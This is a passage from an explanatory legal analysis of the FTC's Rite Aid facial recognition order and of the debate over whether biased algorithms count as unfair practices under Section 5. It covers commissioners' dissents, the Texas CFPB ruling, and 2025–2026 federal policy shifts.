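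The order also binds Rite Aid's "successors and assigns". CVS took over 63 former Rite Aid stores and prescription files from 626 pharmacies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). This probably does not make CVS a successor, because a company that buys some of a bankrupt firm's assets does not usually take on the firm's other obligations. If CVS is not a successor, the ban no longer applies to any stores.

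Other retailers still use the technology. Yu (2026) reports in *Grocery Outlet uses facial recognition technology at some Bay Area stores* that some of the chain's San Francisco Bay Area stores compare shoppers with retailers' watchlists and post a small sign near the entrance. A small sign might well fail the order's "difficult to miss" standard, but that standard binds only Rite Aid. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) describes the technology as "virtually unregulated" in Washington state. Some local governments have acted. Erie County banned private companies from collecting biometric data after the supermarket chain Wegmans used facial recognition, according to Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026).

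British supermarkets, which are outside the FTC's reach, are expanding their use of facial recognition faster. Sainsbury's planned to expand it from just over 55 stores to as many as 200 by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). The company says that 90% of the people its system identifies do not come back. That figure may show deterrence, but it is not evidence of accuracy, because an innocent customer whom staff throw out may also stay away. Staff have wrongly ejected at least one shopper after an alert, which led to an apology and a promise of more training.

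In November 2026 the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026), citing the *Daily Mail*, reported that Tesco would adopt facial recognition in 3,000 stores. Tesco's system searches recorded images afterwards and sends no alert while the shopper is in the store. This avoids the hurried confrontations at the door that caused much of the harm at Rite Aid, but a wrong match could still put an innocent person under suspicion. The FTC's order would also have banned Rite Aid from using such a system, because it covers any analysis of faces to investigate theft, whether live or not.

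## Whether a biased algorithm is an unfair practice

The Rite Aid order binds no other retailer, so another retailer that uses facial recognition has to consider what the FTC could prove against it in a new case. That depends on which of two theories of algorithmic unfairness the agency relies on. Under the narrow theory, a company acts unfairly if it carelessly uses an error-prone system and the errors injure people. Under the broad theory, discrimination is itself an unfair practice, even in parts of the economy that civil rights law does not cover.

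The narrow and broad theories differ in what they count as the injury. The narrow theory covers harm that doesn't depend on how anyone else was treated, such as staff wrongly accusing a shopper of theft. The broad theory relies on a comparison between consumers. A car buyer who pays $300 more in interest than a similar White buyer may still have received an ordinary loan at an ordinary price, and the injury appears only when someone compares the two loans.

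### What the Rite Aid complaint needs

Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* presents Rite Aid as the FTC's first action to allege that discriminatory use of AI was unfair. But most of the failures it lists, such as the lack of testing and training, could have hurt any shopper. Only two, the placement of the cameras and the failure to check whether errors varied by race or sex, concern particular groups. Count I, which does not mention race or sex, would stand without those two.

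Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who joined the Commission in 2024 and became its chairman in 2025, seems to have read the case the same way. He opposed the broad theory, so he had reason to list every use of it. But *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) lists only three earlier complaints that supported it, all filed since 2022, against the car dealers Passport and Rhinelander and the cash-advance company FloatMe. It omits Rite Aid, although the FTC had sued the company between the Rhinelander and FloatMe cases.

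The narrow theory also has some support in the courts. In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, where the FTC later sued Rite Aid, let the agency pursue an unfairness case against the hotel company Wyndham. The FTC alleged that Wyndham's weak computer security had let hackers steal guests' data. It accused Wyndham of neglecting reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, as it later accused Rite Aid. The Rite Aid case was easier in one respect, because the company's own staff confronted the shoppers, whereas outsiders stole the data from Wyndham. But the Wyndham court did not have to decide whether a mistaken identification is the kind of injury that makes carelessness unfair.

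### The case for the broad theory

Black shoppers may have no federal discrimination claim against a drugstore whose software misidentifies them more often than it does White shoppers, if nobody intended the disparity. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in hotels, restaurants, theaters and similar places, but it omits ordinary shops and does not cover sex. A federal law from 1866 guarantees people of every race the same right to make contracts, but it applies only to intentional discrimination. Some shoppers can turn to state law, since many states' public accommodations laws cover shops.

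*Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) recounts that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, proposed in 2020 to use Section 5 as a "gap-filler" against discrimination across the economy. He argued that enforcers rarely find direct evidence of racist intent, so they need to look at disparate impact. As machine learning spread, he also wanted the FTC to use its unfairness power against discriminatory algorithms.

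The FTC first charged disparate impact as an unfair practice in October 2022, in a case about employees' decisions rather than an algorithm. Passport Automotive, a group of car dealerships, added a standard markup of two percentage points to the interest rate on loans it arranged. Employees could lower the markup if a customer had a competing offer or could afford only a limited monthly payment. Passport did not enforce its requirement that they document the reason. The FTC alleged that Black customers paid on average $291 more in interest than similar White customers, and Latino customers $235 more.

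The agency charged this conduct both as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and as an unfair practice under Section 5. Mayer Brown (2022) called the unfairness count "the real bombshell". In the FTC's view, the higher charges met each part of the unfairness test because customers lost money, they could not reasonably have avoided the loss, and no benefit to them or to competition outweighed it.

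In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, and Solon Barocas, a researcher at Microsoft, argue for this approach. They say the FTC can reach more industries, companies, harms and business practices than discrimination law can. Employment discrimination law, for example, mainly binds employers, while the FTC could also pursue the vendor that sold them biased hiring software. According to The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), they believe the agency could do this without a new act of Congress.

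Selbst and Barocas suggest modeling enforcement on the FTC's data security cases. That model suits the narrow theory better, because in those cases the agency asks whether a company took reasonable care, not whether the harm fell equally on different groups.

The FTC's May 2023 policy statement on biometric information is also closer to the narrow theory. The agency warned of bias and discrimination, but most of the practices it listed as potentially unfair are forms of carelessness, such as failing to assess foreseeable harms, act on known risks, vet vendors, train staff or monitor the technology. Seven months later, the FTC alleged much the same failures in its complaint against Rite Aid. The statement gave that complaint little support, because FTC policy statements do not have the force of law, as the law firm Steptoe points out, and this one came almost three years after Rite Aid had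 stopped using the system.

### What the dissenting commissioners argued

The Commission approved the Passport case 4–1, but two commissioners opposed the unfairness count. Phillips (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, argued that when Congress bans discrimination, it says so explicitly, names the protected groups and specifies the settings, such as jobs, housing or credit. Section 5 contains none of this. He warned that under the broad theory, the FTC could condemn a company for treating loyal customers better than new ones. He saw the supposed gaps in civil rights law as deliberate choices by Congress.

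Supporters can reply that Congress left "unfair" open-ended so that the FTC could act against injuries Congress had not foreseen. In *Joint Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024) relied on the unfairness test itself when the FTC charged Coulter, an Arizona dealership group, in August 2024. The agency alleged that Latino customers had paid Coulter nearly $1,200 more in interest and add-ons than similar White customers. The three Democrats asked which part of the test their opponents thought the charge failed: whether the customers had lost money, whether they could have avoided it, or whether overcharging them had some benefit.

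They also rejected the idea that conduct escapes Section 5 because another law already forbids it, since enforcers routinely bring several charges over the same conduct. This answers Phillips's complaint that the Passport count was redundant, but not the objection about areas where Congress chose not to ban discrimination, which is where the broad theory would matter most.

The dissenters did identify a problem with how the FTC applied the test. The agency has to show that a practice causes an injury, but according to Phillips, in Passport it treated the unequal result as both the practice and the injury. Holyoak argued in the Coulter case that the practice was a neutral policy and that the FTC should have assessed that policy. For instance, letting employees discount a markup saves some customers money, and the FTC would have to count that as a benefit.

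The FTC might have answered this objection by charging Passport with failing to supervise its employees' discounts. That charge would have resembled the one against Rite Aid, because Passport had written rules for discounts and ignored them. But the FTC would still have had to compare customers to find an injury.

Phillips also pointed to a defense that the unfairness test lacks. Under the Fair Housing Act, a landlord who shows a legitimate need for a policy wins unless the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory way to meet that need. The FTC could condemn the same policy by deciding that its harms outweighed its benefits. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a legitimate need would usually count as a benefit, and a court could review the FTC's weighing.

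In a weaker example, Phillips wrote that the FTC could bring a case against a music service whose algorithm recommends more male artists than female ones. The artists who lose out are not using the service as consumers, and a listener who hears more men than women has hardly suffered a substantial injury.

In the Coulter case, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) added that it was implausible that Congress had passed the broadest antidiscrimination law in American history in 1938 and nobody had noticed until 2022. Novelty alone is a weak objection, since the FTC also applies the 1938 language to data security, a use that Phillips approved of. But Congress has passed many civil rights laws with carefully chosen limits and no comparable general law on data security, so its silence about discrimination in Section 5 is more telling.

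### The Texas ruling

A court came closest to deciding the question in *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB*. By 2022, Chopra was director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a separate agency that supervises lenders. That March, the CFPB told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice and to check whether companies tested for it. Business and banking groups sued. Judge J. Campbell Barker of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck the policy down in his *Opinion and Order* (2023).

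Barker applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance, and found that the CFPB lacked that permission. Congress had told the agency to protect consumers from unfair practices "and from discrimination", which suggests that the two are different. The definition of unfairness also mentions neither discrimination nor protected groups. The CFPB pointed out that the definition came from the FTC Act, but Barker found that interpretations of it under that Act had changed over the decades. He cited Selbst and Barocas, who acknowledged that their position "may not be obvious".

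Holyoak argued that the ruling also undermines the FTC's theory, because the two laws define unfairness in almost the same words. But the FTC Act has no sentence listing unfairness and discrimination side by side. And Barker held only that the language was too vague to grant so large a power, not that unfairness excludes discrimination. He conceded that the CFPB's argument had "a certain appeal".

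A court might also decline to apply the major questions doctrine to a complaint against one car dealer, because an agency claims less power in such a complaint than in an instruction covering the financial industry. In *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB*, the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, told the appeals court that the doctrine is only for extraordinary cases in which an agency tries to transform its own authority, and that even the CFPB's policy was too modest to trigger it.

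The appeals court never ruled on this. The CFPB dropped its appeal under new leadership, and the court dismissed the case on 30 April 2025, as the law firm Orrick (2025) reported. Barker's decision stands, but other courts do not have to follow it. Ferguson had made the same point about district court decisions in general when he replied to the Democrats' citations in the Coulter case.

The ruling is a much smaller obstacle to the narrow theory. Barker left the CFPB free to pursue conduct that would be unfair even without the agency's new position on discrimination. By that reasoning, the FTC can still act against careless misidentification, because a false accusation is harmful no matter who is accused.

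### Settlements in place of rulings

Passport, Coulter and Rite Aid all settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC had read the law correctly. The day after the Coulter complaint, the Commission approved another against Asbury, a dealership group that, unlike Coulter, intended to fight. Ferguson described the discrimination in the two cases as substantively identical, but this time the Commission charged it only under credit law.

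Ferguson inferred that the majority did not want a court to examine its theory. In this account, the FTC tries out a new theory on a company that would rather settle, then cites the settlement as precedent against the next company. Businesses feel pressure to comply even though no court has agreed with the agency, because an investigation alone can take years and lead to large legal fees.

The majority may have left the unfairness count out of the Asbury case for a more ordinary reason. The credit count already covered the same conduct, so adding a disputed count to a contested case would have been risky and gained little. By that reasoning, though, the unfairness count seems to have added only a precedent to the case against Coulter.

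Ferguson's criticism partly applies to Rite Aid, because a settlement is not evidence that a court would have agreed with the FTC. But a judge could have ruled for the FTC by extending the reasoning of the Wyndham case from stolen data to mistaken identity, without deciding whether Section 5 bans discrimination.

### The FTC's later course

In December 2024 all five commissioners agreed to charge IntelliVision with deception, rather than unfairness, for advertising its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it claimed. The final order, issued in January 2025, forbids the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without reliable testing.

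In the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson declined to define bias. He wrote that it could mean unequal error rates, but that it might instead depend on the developers' intentions, their diligence, or whether a disparity reflects real differences in the world. He reasoned that because IntelliVision had used the word without explaining it, the company needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might take from it.

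This approach avoids the dispute over what fairness requires, because the company sets its own standard by advertising it. But it would not have helped much in the Rite Aid case, where the harm to shoppers came from a system most of them did not know about, rather than from a promise that it was unbiased. A company can also avoid such a charge by making no claims about bias.

In April 2025, President Trump turned federal policy against the broad theory with Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It also required the FTC's chairman and other officials to review pending cases that relied on such liability, including cases under laws against unfair practices. The FTC can still use the narrow theory under this order, because that theory does not require showing that errors fell more heavily on one group.

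In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the agency canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company it had accused of selling an AI writing assistant that helped users write misleading reviews. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warned that "little should be considered safe". According to another law firm, Mintz (2026), the Rytr decision was the first action under the review, and the FTC rarely cancels a consent order unless the company asks.

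The Rite Aid order was therefore still in place five months into the review. It would also be harder to challenge on the same grounds, because Rite Aid's staff had actually confronted people, while the concern about Rytr was what customers might do with its tool. Since Rite Aid has now closed its stores, the order is very unlikely to be holding back innovation there.

The FTC's website also still lists the *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* and identifies Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya as former commissioners. Their successors may not intend to enforce it. In January 2026, the agency's consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its plans for new rules, Data Privacy + Security Insider reported.

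The FTC has since used its authority over deception to address the opposite concern, that companies may alter AI outputs in the name of fairness. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In response, the FTC proposed a policy statement on 1 July 2026 by a 2–0 vote, with comments open until 31 July. The FTC argued that AI companies may deceive consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological aims, because consumers reasonably expect objectivity and accuracy.

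The FTC also argued that federal law overrides conflicting state laws on this point, even though Congress never said so expressly. The agency cited Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. As passed in 2024, that law required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The duty resembles what the FTC demanded of Rite Aid, although Colorado's definition of discrimination includes unlawful disparate impact.

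It is doubtful that the federal ban on deception overrides state law here. The FTC objects to steering that companies do not disclose, so a company that adjusted its model to comply with Colorado's law and told its customers could apparently obey both. A court would also have to decide for itself whether the laws conflict, since a policy statement, proposed or final, does not have the force of law.

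The proposal's effect also depends on what counts as a truthful output. A false match is not truthful, so a shop that corrects software prone to misidentifying Black women makes its outputs more accurate, which is hard to call distortion. A lender that changes accurate predictions because they disadvantage a group is easier to accuse of distortion, at least if it keeps the change secret. The proposal could therefore block some of the remedies that the broad theory might require, but it would not excuse a retailer for ignoring false matches.
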